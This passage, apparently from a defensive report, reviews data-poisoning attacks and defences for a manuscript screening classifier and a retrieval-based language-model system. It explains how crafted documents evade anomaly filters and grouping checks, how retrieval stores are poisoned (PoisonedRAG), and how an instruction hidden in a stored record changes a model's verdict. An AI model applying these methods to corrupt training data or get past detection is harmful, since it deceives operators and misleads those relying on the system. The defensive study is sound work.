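The reason is simplest for the support vector machine, whose penalty grows in a straight line as a document's score gets worse. Each document that incurs a penalty pulls on the weights in proportion to its list of numbers, x. The combined pull of m such documents from one class is:

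x₁ + x₂ + … + x_m = m · x̄

Here x̄ is the average of the m documents, so m copies of it have exactly as much influence as the originals. A filter that accepts everything within a certain distance of the class centre will accept x̄ if it accepts the originals, because x̄ is no further from the centre than the furthest of them.

The proof assumes that the filter's limits stay fixed and that a document can be copied a fractional number of times. Real emails contain whole numbers of words, so the researchers rounded the results at random. This scattered the documents a little, so they repeated each rounded document two or three times to keep the group tight.

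### Staying inside the threshold

Grouping does little against the distance and slab filters, because 3% of the documents cannot move a class centre very far. The attacker instead searches for the most damaging documents that the filter would still accept. The threshold limits the effect of each document, but the attacker can push every document to that limit, which honest authors have no reason to do.

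The loss filter has a different weakness, which is that the classifier it relies on has also been trained on the poison. In the KKT and min-max attacks, the attacker first chooses a faulty classifier as the goal, then uses only crafted documents that this classifier would fit well. If the attack succeeds, the filter's classifier is close to the faulty one, so the crafted documents appear to have the right labels.

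Koh and colleagues doubt that a better description of normal documents would solve the problem, because for some kinds of data an attacker can shift the averages substantially even if the description is perfect. One of their examples is data that follow a bell curve in many dimensions.

Suppose the screening service uses embeddings of 768 numbers, each varying independently with a standard deviation of 1. An honest manuscript then lies about √768, or 27.7, units from the centre, in a random direction. Suppose an outsider adds 300 manuscripts to 10,000 honest ones, and all 300 lie 27.7 units from the centre in the same direction. Each is at a typical distance, but together they move the average by 27.7 × 300/10,300, or 0.81 units. That is about 17 times as far as 300 extra honest manuscripts would usually move it, because honest ones lie in different directions and mostly cancel out.

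### Poisoning the filter itself

The filter is vulnerable in the same way if the service calculates the centre from unverified submissions. Thirty documents placed 10 units to one side of the centre of 1,000 others move the centre by 30 × 10/1,030, or about 0.29 units. The accepted region moves with it, so further documents on that side can lie slightly farther from the original centre and still pass, while honest documents on the other side must lie slightly closer to it.

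Adapting to the shifting filter adds little to an attack when the poisoned share is small. When Koh and colleagues let the influence attack adapt in this way, error on the Enron dataset rose by only a few percentage points. The effect was larger on handwritten 1s and 7s with poison equal to 30% of the clean data. There the attack added 7.5 percentage points of error when it adapted and 1.1 when it didn't.

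An attacker has more to gain from a filter that updates itself continuously. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2012) studies filters that compare each new document with a running average and then add accepted documents to that average. Suppose such a filter accepts any document within 10 units of the average, and each accepted document counts for a thousandth of the new average. If an attacker sends all the documents and places each one exactly at the limit, in the same direction, each moves the average by 0.01 units. After 1,000 documents the average has moved 10 units, and the filter accepts documents it would have rejected at the start.

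Honest submissions pull the centre back. If 3% of arrivals are crafted, the centre settles about 0.31 units from where it started (10 × 3/97). If 30% are crafted, it settles about 4.3 units away. Kloft and Laskov similarly conclude that poisoning works well against an unprotected filter, but that capping the attacker's share of the traffic strictly limits the damage, as does suspending updates when the filter starts rejecting too many honest items.

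In *ANTIDOTE* (2009), Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues attacked a detector based on the same principle as the SVD score. The detector learned the main patterns of traffic on a large computer network and flagged anything that did not fit them. An attacker who sent extra traffic beforehand could make a later attack resemble one of the normal patterns. Increasing the extra traffic slowly over several weeks made this preparation harder to notice. The researchers also built a detector using robust statistics, which limit the influence of extreme values, and poisoning had much less effect on it.

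Outsiders cannot change a trusted set, so it avoids this problem. It can also stop crafted documents from making one another look normal. Koh and colleagues mention a nearest-neighbour detector by Paudice and colleagues (2018) that measures distance only to trusted documents, so six near-identical manuscripts would look as isolated as one. But six legitimate manuscripts on a new hazard would also look isolated until someone verified them and added them to the trusted set. When the study appeared, it was still unclear whether a small trusted set could stop attackers without rejecting unfamiliar but legitimate documents.

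### How far the result reaches

The attacks in these experiments used information that an outsider would rarely have, namely the complete clean training set, the training method and the documents later used to test the classifier. Without the test documents, the classifier's error on the Enron dataset fell from 23.7% to 19.0% for the min-max attack and from 18.3% to 10.9% for the influence attack, but the attacker still had the clean training set. Koh and colleagues expect that a similar dataset could replace it, because the attacks depend mainly on averages over the training data, but they did not test this.

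Guessing the training method wrong hurt the attacker more. The researchers tried training the classifier in a single pass through the data and, separately, with a different penalty for wrong answers. The attacks still worked against four of the filters, but the loss filter now reduced the damage substantially. An operator could therefore benefit from keeping the training method private, though the researchers point out that an attacker could respond by choosing documents with a wider safety margin.

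The term λρ(f) in the training formula penalises complicated rules. Increasing it generally raised the error of a classifier protected by the distance filter, even though it limits how much any one document can change the classifier. A more restricted classifier is less able to fit both the crafted and the honest documents, so it makes more errors on the honest ones.

The labels are a more serious obstacle for an outsider. The attacker in the study chose them, and a careful reader might not have agreed with them. People who submit manuscripts to the screening service usually cannot choose the labels, so they would need the service to mislabel their documents or would have to find documents that harm the system even when correctly labelled.

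The crafted "emails" were also lists of word counts that nobody had to write as text. Koh and colleagues acknowledge that such a list might not correspond to any grammatical sentence and that a human expert might notice something odd, but they were interested in systems with too much data for people to read. For a service whose staff read every manuscript, the 24% error is evidence only about the filter, not about whether staff would notice the crafted submissions.

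The damage also depended on the data. On photos of dogs and fish, 3% poisoned data raised the error from about 1% to 8%, while the error on handwritten 1s and 7s barely changed. This fits the later finding by Suya and colleagues that well-separated classes are harder to poison. All the classifiers were linear, so the results don't show whether the same attacks would work on neural networks.

### Poison that resembles ordinary data

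Later attacks on neural networks did not need tight groups of unusual examples. In *Witches' Brew* (2021), Geiping, Fowl and colleagues made slight changes to correctly labelled images so that a network trained on them would misclassify one chosen image. The poisoned images were not outliers among the clean ones.

Furukawa and Oprea's September 2026 study of crowdsourced training data more closely resembles the screening service because it used text. The poisoned examples were meant to make the model reveal other contributors' questions. Each one paired a request for a question on a topic, such as quadratic equations, with a genuine mathematics question.

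The researchers ran the three text anomaly detectors, each set to flag 2% of the examples, on the requests, the responses and the two together. They had not designed the poisoned examples to evade these detectors, yet five of the nine combinations found none of them. A detector called CVDD had the best balance between catches and false alarms, finding 39% of the poisoned examples when run on responses alone. Another, called DATE, found 40% when run on requests alone, but only 2% of the examples it flagged were poisoned.

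This is strong evidence against relying on anomaly scores to find well-written text. It is weaker evidence about risk scores, because the attack extracted data and did not change any classification. An attacker who wants to make harmless manuscripts look risky may have to submit more unusual documents.

The poisoned examples also had an obvious weakness that the test missed because the researchers removed duplicates before running the detectors. The attack used five topics, with 20 questions on each and one standard request per topic, so the 100 examples contained only five different requests. DATE's 40% on requests is consistent with duplicates having been removed, since it would be two out of five. A simple count of repeated text would have shown each request appearing 20 times. An attacker could reword the requests, but the researchers did not run the detectors on a reworded version.

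### Looking for the group

Repetition is also a weakness of the attacks by Koh and colleagues. A duplicate check is designed to find documents like the six near-identical manuscripts that get past a nearest-neighbour score. The researchers noted that an attacker could avoid this by adding a little random variation to each document. That would defeat a search for exact copies, but near-duplicate methods such as MinHash can match documents despite small differences. McAfee's researchers noticed the ransomware variants on VirusTotal because many similar files had arrived within a short time.

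An operator can also look for groups of submissions that share no wording. In the example with 300 manuscripts, each one was a normal distance from the centre, but it was abnormal for so many to lie in the same direction. Honest manuscripts have a variance of 1 in every direction, and the 300 crafted ones raise the variance in their shared direction to about 23. The spectral score used by Tran and colleagues is designed to detect this kind of increase.

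To avoid this, the attacker has to give up some of the effect. If the service investigates any direction in which the variance has doubled, the attacker can place the 300 manuscripts only about 6 units along their shared direction, and must make them vary like honest ones in every other respect. The manuscripts then move the average by 0.17 units instead of 0.81. In real embeddings, honest manuscripts on the same subject also form groups, so an operator would have to tolerate more variance and the attacker would give up less of the effect.

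The Enron experiments give some idea of how much less damage an attack does when its documents are scattered instead of grouped. The influence attack caused an error of 18.3% with grouped documents, while an older version with scattered documents caused no more than 11%. The gap is not entirely due to grouping, because the older version also lacked another improvement worth a few percentage points. Its documents were also not designed to be both varied and hard to detect.

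Arrival times can also reveal a group. Koh and colleagues describe a method by Cretu and colleagues (2008), who reasoned that in data collected over a long period, an attack will usually be confined to a few short intervals. The service could compare each month's manuscripts with those from other months and look for a sudden concentration. An attacker can avoid this by spreading submissions over a year, but then has to wait longer for results. As with similarity, a real event, such as the discovery of a new pathogen, can produce the same pattern.

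### Whether language models remove the cost

Writing hundreds of different documents used to take a lot of work, but language models have made it much less work. For example, two of the websites that Zhang and colleagues studied generated new pages that hardly ever repeated one another, so a search for repeated text would find little.

However, different wording does not guarantee that documents will fit in with honest ones. Furukawa and Oprea compared two versions of their attack. In one, the attacker submitted questions from the same dataset as the honest contributions. In the other, the attacker had to get the questions from a chatbot, which the researchers simulated with Google's gemini-3.6-flash. They asked for seven or eight different opening words on each topic to vary the questions.

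Poison questions generated by a chatbot usually worked less well than questions taken from the real dataset, which did better in six of the eight comparisons. With one 14-billion-parameter model trained on mathematics, an attacker could recover 2.4% of the other contributors' questions almost word for word without any poisoning, 3.5% with the chatbot's questions and 8.4% with the real ones. The researchers suggest that the chatbot's questions may have been repetitive or different in character from the honest contributors' questions.

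For now, language models seem to have removed most of the work of writing varied documents, but not all of the work of making them effective. The comparison is only a rough guide, because the attacker who used real questions had unusually good material, and one with a better model or more careful instructions might match those results. The researchers also ran the anomaly detectors only on the version with real questions, so it is unknown whether the generated ones would have been easier to catch.

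## Testing a submission's effect and limiting each source

Even a crafted manuscript that looks ordinary must change the classifier to be useful to the attacker, and someone must submit it. An operator can therefore test how a document would change the classifier before training on it, or limit the influence of any one document or sender.

### Reject on negative impact

Nelson and colleagues proposed a test called Reject On Negative Impact (RONI) in the same 2008 paper as their attacks on SpamBayes. RONI trains the filter with and without a new email and compares the two versions' errors on other emails with known labels. If the filter makes clearly more errors with the new email, the operator leaves that email out of the training set.

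For each new email, the researchers drew 20 training emails and 50 test emails at random from the filter's existing mail, half of it spam. They did this five times and averaged the change in errors. The small training set makes the test sensitive to a single email. If a word appears in one of ten legitimate emails and in none of ten spam emails, adding one spam email that contains it raises its raw score from 0 to 0.48. In the screening service's full training set, one more document raised a rare word's score only to 0.05.

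In the test, each dictionary attack email caused the filter to misjudge at least 6.8 more legitimate emails on average, while each ordinary spam email caused it to misjudge at most 4.4 more. A threshold between those figures would have caught every attack email without rejecting any of the 120 ordinary spam emails in the comparison. Nelson and colleagues call these experiments preliminary. They ran the test only on spam, so the results don't show how often it would reject an honest email from the legitimate class. The margin was also narrow, since an ordinary spam email could cause new errors on nearly a fifth of the roughly 25 legitimate emails in a test set.

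RONI could not distinguish the focused attack from ordinary spam. That attack harms one future message, and the test emails may contain nothing like that message. The screening service would have the same problem if an attacker targeted a laboratory method that no manuscript in its trusted set mentioned. Adding manuscripts on likely targets to the trusted set would help, but the operator would have to guess the targets.

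A second weakness is that RONI tests documents one at a time. *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* (2018) points out that documents with little effect individually may pass the test and still cause errors together. In the SpamBayes example, the harmless manuscript has ten rare words. If the service adds crafted documents containing all ten words to its full training set, the first nine documents leave the manuscript's verdict at low-risk, and the tenth moves it to unsure. Each of the ten documents would appear to do no harm if tested separately against the clean training set.

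The same paper describes a variant for use after someone notices a mistake. It looks for training documents that affect the mistaken verdict rather than average accuracy. This would suit a complaint from an author whose harmless manuscript the service held back. But it still examines documents one at a time, so it may also miss a group of documents whose individual effects are small.

### Testing a source's documents together

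If many crafted documents come from one sender, the operator can test them as a batch. In *Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning Models*, Baracaldo, Chen and colleagues (2017) group training data by a recorded feature of its origin, such as a user account or device. They train the classifier with and without each group, and remove the group if accuracy on a trusted set is higher without it. This reveals the documents' combined effect and requires far fewer training runs than RONI, because the number of runs depends on the number of sources rather than documents.

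They also describe a version for operators without a trusted set. It splits each source's data between training and evaluation, and when it tests a source, it removes that source's data from both. In a small simulation, the researchers added 30 poisoned examples to 200 legitimate ones. When they removed the poison only from the training data, measured accuracy fell from 82% to 78%, because the poisoned evaluation examples now counted as errors. The source would therefore have passed the test. When they removed the poison from the evaluation data as well, accuracy rose to 93%, which exposed the poison.

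Baracaldo and colleagues report that their method outperformed a calibrated version of RONI in simulations of networks of data-collecting devices. Each compromised device sent only poisoned data and each uncompromised device only legitimate data, which makes batches easier to judge than if an attacker mixed the two. The attacks also aimed to reduce overall accuracy, and a targeted attack could still pass because the comparison depends on what the trusted set contains.

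The method assumes that the attacker controls only some of the sources. If one account sends the screening service 101 crafted manuscripts, removing that account's batch removes the whole attack, but the batch test is no better than testing documents singly when 101 accounts send one each. The published rule removes a batch if doing so improves accuracy at all, so an honest source could also be excluded from the training set by chance. A laboratory working on a new hazard would be at particular risk, because its manuscripts may not improve verdicts on a trusted set of older cases.

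### Letting separately trained models vote

Partitioned training limits the influence of crafted documents without trying to identify them. In *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020), a fixed rule assigns each training document to one of k groups. The rule computes a number from the document itself, divides it by k and uses the remainder as the group number, so adding other documents can't move that document to a different group. The operator trains one model on each group, and the class predicted by the most models becomes the verdict.

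A crafted document enters only one group, so it can change at most one vote. Suppose 50 models vote 38 to 12 that a manuscript is low-risk. Changing one vote narrows the lead by two, so 12 crafted documents can reduce it to 26 to 24 at most, and the verdict stands. A thirteenth can at most force a 25–25 tie, which a rule fixed in advance decides. In general, the number of added or deleted documents that cannot change the verdict is at least:

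(votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up) / 2

The operator rounds the result down. If a tie would go to the runner-up class, the operator first subtracts one vote from the lead. The guarantee holds regardless of the documents' contents, their labels or the attacker's knowledge. It applies to each verdict separately, so a manuscript on which the models disagree has less protection than one on which they all agree.

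Levine and Feizi tested the method on images. The table shows how many added or deleted training images the guarantee covers for at least half of the test images. A test image counts toward that half only if the system classified it correctly.

| Training images | Models | Changes covered | Accuracy without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60,000 handwritten digits | 1,200 | 448 | 95.9% |
| 60,000 handwritten digits | 3,000 | 509 | 93.4% |
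| 39,209 traffic signs | 50 | 20 | 89.2% |
| 39,209 traffic signs | 100 | 4 | 55.9% |
| 50,000 photographs (CIFAR-10) | 50 | 9 | 70.2% |
| 50,000 photographs (CIFAR-10) | 250 | 5 | 55.7% |

More models allow a larger lead, but each has less data to learn from. The digits are simple enough to learn from a few dozen examples, so thousands of models can still vote usefully. On the traffic signs and photographs, adding models reduced both accuracy and the guarantee. Sorting manuscripts by misuse risk is probably closer to these harder tasks.

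The guarantee is therefore too small to protect against mass submission. It can never exceed half the number of models, so with 50 models it covers at most 25 crafted documents, even when all the models agree. To cover the 101 manuscripts in the SpamBayes example, the service would need about 203 models in complete agreement, each trained on only about 50 documents. Splitting the data also leaves the poisoned share roughly unchanged. If 101 crafted manuscripts and 10,000 honest ones are divided among 50 models, each model trains on about 202 documents, of which about two, or 1%, are crafted. If that share is enough to corrupt one classifier, it may also corrupt most of the 50.

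The guarantee is a worst-case limit, so a real attack may need more documents than it covers. Other defences might not be able to guarantee much more. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that partitioned training, combined with the most data-efficient learning method, comes within a constant factor of the best possible guarantee. This conclusion depends on the conjecture, which is unproven.

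Training several small models can take less time than training one large one. Wang and Feizi (2023), in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, used narrower networks as the number of models increased. On about 1.3 million small photographs, 16 narrow networks took 2.9 hours to train in total, compared with 5.3 hours for one full-sized network. Classifying 50,000 images was slower, taking 78 seconds with the 16 networks and 14 seconds with the single one.

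The amount of data is a tighter limit on the number of models. Wang and Feizi suggest a rough maximum of the training set's size divided by the number of examples needed to learn the task. If the screening service needed 1,000 manuscripts to learn what makes one risky, its 10,000 manuscripts would support about ten models, and the guarantee would cover at most five documents.

### Assigning documents by source

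The same voting argument could extend to large batches from one source, although Levine and Feizi did not test this. The service could assign manuscripts to models by verified source instead of by content. All of one source's manuscripts would then go to the same model, so that source could change only one vote however many it sent. With a vote of 38 to 12, the guarantee would cover 12 sources instead of 12 documents.

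This works only if it is hard for one attacker to obtain many identities. An attacker with 13 verified accounts could reach 13 models. Email addresses are easy to get, and the spammers who voted "not spam" used hijacked accounts. Verification through an institution would be harder for an attacker to get, but it could exclude independent researchers. The groups would also be uneven, because a large laboratory might fill most of one model's training set with manuscripts on a single subject. That could lower accuracy and reduce the leads that the guarantee depends on.

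### Sending suspicious documents to one model

An example's content can also guide which model it is assigned to. *Protecting machine learning from poisoning attacks* (Bena, Anisetti and colleagues, 2025) describes an ensemble (a group of models that vote) that first estimates how likely each training example is to be poisoned. The system checks whether the example lies near the boundary between the classes, and how far it is from its neighbours in each class and from the two class centres. In the most successful version, the examples that fail the most checks all go to one model, so they stay in use but can corrupt only one vote. The system distributes the rest evenly.

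The researchers tested this on Spambase, a collection of emails described by 57 features such as word frequencies. They relabelled some spam emails as legitimate, poisoning 2% to 11% of the training data. A single classifier's recall (the share of spam it caught) fell from 0.918 without poisoning to an average of 0.804 across all these attacks.

The ensemble raised recall by an average of 0.02, compared with 0.014 for an ensemble that assigned examples by a fixed rule like Levine and Feizi's. In a test set with about 450 spam emails, the first would catch roughly nine more and the second roughly six more. The risk-based versions did not help on average when 5% or less of the data was poisoned. They helped more when a larger share was poisoned, but an outsider would find it harder to poison that much.

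Knowing exactly which examples were poisoned would have helped much more. Removing them all raised average recall to 0.874, and sending them all to one model raised it to 0.845. On a second dataset, of molecules, the ensemble did worse than a single classifier even when the poisoned examples were known. Bena and colleagues attribute this to the dataset's small size and to the poisoned examples being concentrated in a few regions.

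The researchers also chose the thresholds for the checks separately for each attack, which an operator facing an unknown attack couldn't do. The attacker in their experiments didn't try to avoid the checks. If the screening service sent suspicious manuscripts to one model, honest manuscripts on a new hazard might also all go to that model, and the others could outvote it.

### Comparing documents with confirmed poison

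An operator who has already found some crafted documents can use them to look for more. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method that needs only a few verified examples, some clean and some poisoned. The main test on CIFAR-10 used 22 verified images: two clean ones from each of the ten classes and two poisoned ones.

SAGE converts each image into an embedding with a network trained on a separate dataset, so the poison can't influence the conversion. It then estimates how likely an unverified image is to be poisoned:

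p = Σ exp(τ·s_j) · g_j / Σ exp(τ·s_j)

The sums run over the verified examples. The similarity between the new image and example j is s_j, which is 1 when their embeddings point in the same direction. The value g_j is 1 for a poisoned example and 0 for a clean one, and τ controls how much extra weight the most similar examples get. SAGE removes the image if p is at least 0.5.

With τ at 13, an image with a similarity of 0.9 to the two poisoned examples and 0.6 to the 20 clean ones has a p of 0.83, so SAGE removes it. An image equally similar to all 22 has a p of 2/22, or 0.09, so SAGE keeps it. A manuscript on a new hazard might resemble none of the verified examples, which could give it a high anomaly score but would not alone be a reason for SAGE to remove it.

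The poisoned images in the experiments were correctly labelled and only slightly altered. The first three attacks each aimed to make a network misclassify one chosen image. Without a defence, two of them succeeded in 75% to 100% of trials and the third in 15% to 35%. SAGE found an average of at least 480 of the 500 poisoned images in every setting and reduced the attacks' success rate to 5% or less. Between 35% and 51% of the images it removed were clean, but it removed no more than 2% of the training set. Against one attack, a rival method also reduced the attack's success rate to 5% but discarded about 20,000 images, compared with SAGE's 900.

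SAGE was less effective against four backdoor attacks, whose success rates fell from about 90–94% to between 13% and 46%. On a harder set of photographs, it found only about half of the poisoned images, although the attack's success rate still fell from 30% to 10%. When Han and colleagues picked SAGE's clean examples at random instead of evenly across the classes, it removed between 1,500 and 2,200 clean images, several times as many as before.

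SAGE was tested only on images, and not against attackers who adapt to it. According to the paper, an attacker could make the poisoned examples more varied, so that a few confirmed ones no longer resemble the rest. SAGE also needs at least a couple of confirmed poisoned documents to start from, so it is better suited to cleaning up after a known attack than to detecting one in the first place.

### Caps and provenance records

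A cap limits how many documents from one source enter the training set, but the service still scores every document it receives. Kloft and Laskov's result on capping an attacker's share of traffic supports the general idea, but for classifiers the argument is mainly arithmetic.

If the screening service accepts five manuscripts per source for each retraining, one source could raise the rare word's raw score in the SpamBayes example from 0 to only 0.20, whereas 101 manuscripts would raise it to 0.83. Submitting all 101 would take 21 sources, and submitting the 250 documents that planted a backdoor in language models would take 50. A cap gives less protection when an attacker uses a phrase that no honest author uses, because five harmless manuscripts containing it would be enough to move its SpamBayes score from a neutral 0.50 to 0.08.

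Caps and batch tests both require reliable records of provenance, meaning where each document came from and what happened to it afterwards. *Preventing Machine Learning Poisoning Attacks Using Authentication and Provenance* (Stokes, England and Kane, 2021) proposes using cryptography to protect training data and its history. A digital signature can show that a manuscript came from the holder of a particular key and that nobody has altered it since. Because it can't show that the sender was honest, signatures alone would not stop an outsider from submitting crafted manuscripts under their own name.

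Provenance records are also useful after an attack. *Poison Forensics* (2021) describes tracing a known misclassification back to the training examples responsible. The records can then identify the source of those examples, and the screening service could hold back everything else from that source, including documents that had passed every earlier test.

### Delay, model comparison and rollback

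*Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning* (2023) provides the closest experimental and mathematical support for delaying the use of new documents. It presents a related method that trains models on data from different periods and combines their outputs by vote. The method provides guarantees against attacks that began recently or lasted only a short time, and the operator can use the votes to calculate how recent or short an attack must be for the guarantee to cover a given verdict.

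In a simplified version, the screening service would train one model on each of the last 24 months of manuscripts. If the models voted 17 to 7 that a manuscript was low-risk, an attack confined to four months could reduce the lead to 13 to 11 but not reverse it, however many crafted manuscripts those months contained. An attacker could get round this by sending a few every month. The method would also be slow to pick up new risks, since a hazard first described four months ago would appear in the training data of only four of the 24 models.

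Before putting a retrained model into use, the operator can compare it with the previous one on a trusted set. This is similar to RONI, but tests all the new documents at once. It should reveal an attack like the dictionary attack, and could also reveal a threshold shift like the one in the malware experiment.

Comparing accuracy by subject would reveal a targeted attack better than comparing overall accuracy. If ten of 500 trusted manuscripts concern one laboratory method and the new model wrongly flags all ten, overall accuracy falls by only two percentage points, even though every verdict on that method has changed. Even a comparison by subject would miss a backdoor unless the trusted set contained its trigger.

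If the new model turns out to be poisoned, the operator can roll back to an earlier version while removing the crafted documents and retraining. The case for rollback rests on practical reasoning rather than experiments. Rollback restores service quickly, but the older model lacks whatever the newer one learned from honest submissions. It works only if the operator has kept a version from before the attack began. If the attack was spread over a year, last month's model would be too recent, and the operator would need provenance records to find a version that predates the attack.

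## How a retrieval system is poisoned and defended

If a system looks up past submissions while it scores a new one, a crafted document takes effect as soon as the system indexes it, so delayed retraining and rollback don't protect the system. The system retrieves only the few stored documents closest to the new submission, so a handful of crafted documents can be enough to distort the score, however large the store is.

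### From a stored document to a verdict

Suppose the screening service replaces its classifier with a large language model that is given similar past cases when it judges each manuscript. The service splits every stored manuscript into passages, converts each passage into an embedding, and saves the embedding with the passage's text and the manuscript's risk label. When a new manuscript arrives, the service uses its abstract to find the k most similar passages. The service then gives these passages to the language model, along with the manuscript and an instruction to return a risk class.

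In the invented example below, k is 5 and the new manuscript describes a risky experiment. An attacker has submitted five crafted passages that describe the same kind of experiment as routine. The numbers measure similarity to the new manuscript, and the maximum is 1.

| Place | Before the attack | After the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Honest, high-risk (0.82) | Crafted, low-risk (0.91) |
| 2 | Honest, high-risk (0.79) | Crafted, low-risk (0.90) |
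| 3 | Honest, low-risk (0.77) | Crafted, low-risk (0.88) |
| 4 | Honest, high-risk (0.74) | Crafted, low-risk (0.87) |
| 5 | Honest, high-risk (0.71) | Crafted, low-risk (0.85) |

After the attack, the language model receives no honest passages. The five crafted passages make up 0.05% of a store of 10,000 passages and 0.0005% of a store of a million, but the result is the same in both. A larger store helps only if it contains more honest passages that are very close to this manuscript.

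Splitting manuscripts into passages also helps the attacker, because a long manuscript yields dozens of passages and a single submission could fill all five retrieval slots. Labels are less of an obstacle than in a trained classifier, because the language model reads the text itself. A passage claiming that experts consider a method harmless may influence the verdict whatever label the service gave it.

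### Being retrieved and changing the answer

Early work on these attacks covered only the search step. Zhong, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages*, added crafted passages to a store of 2,681,468 passages from Wikipedia. They tested the attack on questions the attacker had not seen, and counted a success when at least one of the top 20 results was a crafted passage. Against Contriever, an embedding model trained without labelled questions, one crafted passage succeeded for 84% of questions and ten succeeded for 98%. Four other embedding models were harder to attack, and 50 passages succeeded for between 19% and 81% of questions. With 500 passages, less than 0.02% of the store, the success rate was at least 50% for every model in that test.

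The passages also worked outside the subject they were made for. Fifty passages crafted for general-knowledge questions came up in 76% of searches of a collection of 25,657 scientific documents. But the attacker needed access to the embedding model's internals, and passages made for one model almost never worked against another.

Most of these passages were strings of unrelated words. They could displace honest documents in the search results, but they contained nothing that would change a language model's answer. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) addressed both retrieval and generation, and named a condition for each. The search must return the crafted text for the target question (the retrieval condition), and the text must lead the language model to the attacker's answer (the generation condition).

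In tests, an attacker inserted five texts per target question into stores of 2.7, 5.2 and 8.8 million texts. The system retrieved five texts for each question. With Google's PaLM 2 language model, the system gave the attacker's answer to 97%, 99% and 91% of the 100 target questions for the three stores, respectively. Across all eight language models tested, the rate was between 88% and 99%. The attacker could not read the store, query the system or see how the embedding model worked.

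Zou and colleagues also tried texts that were not designed to meet both conditions. The table shows results for the smallest store.

| Content of the crafted texts | Crafted share of the five retrieved texts | Attacker's answer given |
|---|---|---|
| The target question alone | 100% | 3% |
| A string optimised to control the language model | 0% | 2% |
| An instruction to give the false answer | 73% | 62% |
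| The false claim alone | 48% | 69% |
| The target question and the false claim | 96% | 97% |

The first two rows show each condition failing separately. The search always returned copies of the question, but they contained nothing false. It never returned the optimised strings, so the language model didn't see them. The fourth row is more worrying for an operator, because those texts had no wording added to make the search return them. The search still often returned false claims on the right subject, and in the 5.2-million-text store they changed every answer.

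The attacker in these tests knew the target question, which corresponds to the manuscript in the screening service. Someone who wants their own risky manuscript to pass knows its exact text and can submit supporting documents beforehand. An attacker trying to get a rival's manuscript held back has to guess its content, like the contractor who tried to block a competitor's bid.

### A retrieval-based intrusion detector

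These attacks changed answers to factual questions. *Defending Retrieval-Augmented Intrusion Detection Against Knowledge Poisoning and Prompt Injection* (Apurba, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) tested poisoning on a task much closer to risk scoring. Its system classifies network traffic as benign or as one of nine types of attack. The system turns the measurements of each connection into a text description, retrieves the five most similar past records from a store of 2,000 (200 from each class), and has Mistral-7B, a small language model, choose the class.

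The simulated attacker added copies of attack records with the label changed to "benign". The copies kept the original embeddings, so a search for similar attack traffic would rank them highly. The researchers tested the system on 499 new records with 20 to 600 copies added, repeating each test with three random seeds.

They measured performance with the F1 score, which combines recall with the share of the system's detections that are correct. A perfect score is 1. The table gives the average score across the ten classes.

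| Crafted records added, as a share of the original store | F1 without defence | F1 with defence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.270 | 0.274 |
| 1% | 0.265 | 0.270 |
| 5% | 0.242 | 0.241 |
| 10% | 0.225 | 0.216 |
| 20% | 0.201 | 0.186 |
| 30% | 0.167 | 0.154 |

The defence gives each retrieved record a suspicion score and moves suspicious ones down the ranking instead of deleting them. Its most important part compares a record's label with its position. Each class has a centre, calculated from clean data, and a record becomes suspicious if it lies closer to another class's centre than to its own. The penalty is:

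(distance to its own class's centre − distance to the nearest centre) / distance to its own class's centre

A record labelled benign that lies 10 units from the benign centre and 4 units from the centre of an attack class gets a penalty of 0.6. The system multiplies this by 0.3 and subtracts the result, 0.18, from the record's retrieval score. The penalty should work well against relabelled copies, because changing a record's label doesn't change its embedding.

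The defence didn't help much in practice. Apurba and colleagues report a "recovery" of 1.00 at 1% poisoning, falling to 0.57 at 30%, where recovery is the defended system's F1 divided by the system's F1 before any attack. The undefended system scores 0.98 and 0.62 by the same calculation. The defence recovered nothing from 5% poisoning upwards, and from 10% it made the results slightly worse. The researchers acknowledge the lower scores and explain that reordering the records can push useful clean ones out of the top five.

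An earlier version of the defence did more harm, rejecting so many records from rare classes that F1 fell from 0.146 to 0.071 at 1% poisoning in a pilot with 45 test records. A screening service would similarly risk rejecting manuscripts on new hazards, because they may lie far from the centre of any class.

The system was also a weak detector before the attack. XGBoost, a standard decision-tree classifier, scored 0.678 on the same test records. In a separate test of 200 records, the five retrieved records included one of the correct class only 19% of the time, while five picked at random would do so about 41% of the time. A system that retrieves this poorly has less accuracy to lose, so the study may understate how much poisoning would harm a better one.

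One or two crafted records changed nothing. Apurba and colleagues attribute this to the clean records retrieved alongside them. But with 499 searches returning five records each from a store of 2,000, the average record is retrieved only about 1.25 times. Even if a crafted record changed the verdict each time, the overall score would hardly move. The result is therefore weak evidence about the effect of a single document aimed at a single case. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) studies CorruptRAG, an attack limited to one poisoned text per question, and reports better results than earlier attacks.

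Apurba and colleagues also hid an instruction to the language model in a stored record. When the system retrieved that record with four clean ones, the instruction changed the verdict in 0.6% to 2.4% of cases, depending on its wording. When the system retrieved only that record, the rate was 35% to 55%.

### Slanted background for an AI referee

A crafted document may also describe a whole field unfairly without making a false claim about any one case. *When AI reviews science* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 100 papers submitted to ICLR 2025, a machine-learning conference. Two language models scored each paper from 0 to 10, and some runs included summaries of related work that presented the field as flourishing or stagnant.

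| Model | Change with positive summaries | Change with negative summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 | +0.16 | −0.06 |
| GPT 5.1 | +0.03 | −0.31 |

Only the +0.16 and the −0.31 were statistically distinguishable from zero. Both are small compared with the effect of telling the models that a paper came from a lesser-known institution, which lowered scores by 0.85 and 0.59 points. Wang and colleagues put the summaries directly into the model's input, so the experiment measures only the effect of an attacker's material once the search has retrieved it. A shift of 0.3 points would change the verdict only on manuscripts already close to a threshold, but it could still matter if the slanted material came up for every manuscript in a field.

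### Why the success rates differ so much

Attack success rates against undefended systems varied widely between studies. *RAGuard* (Kumar, Nielson and colleagues, 2026) reports rates of 2.9% to 10.1%, compared with more than 90% in most of the tests by Zou and colleagues.

| Study | Crafted material | Measure | Result without defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhong and colleagues | 1 to 500 passages in a store of 2.7 million | Crafted passage in the top 20 | 84% with one passage (Contriever); at least 50% with 500 (all models) |
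| Zou and colleagues | 5 texts per question | Attacker's answer given | 88% to 99% |
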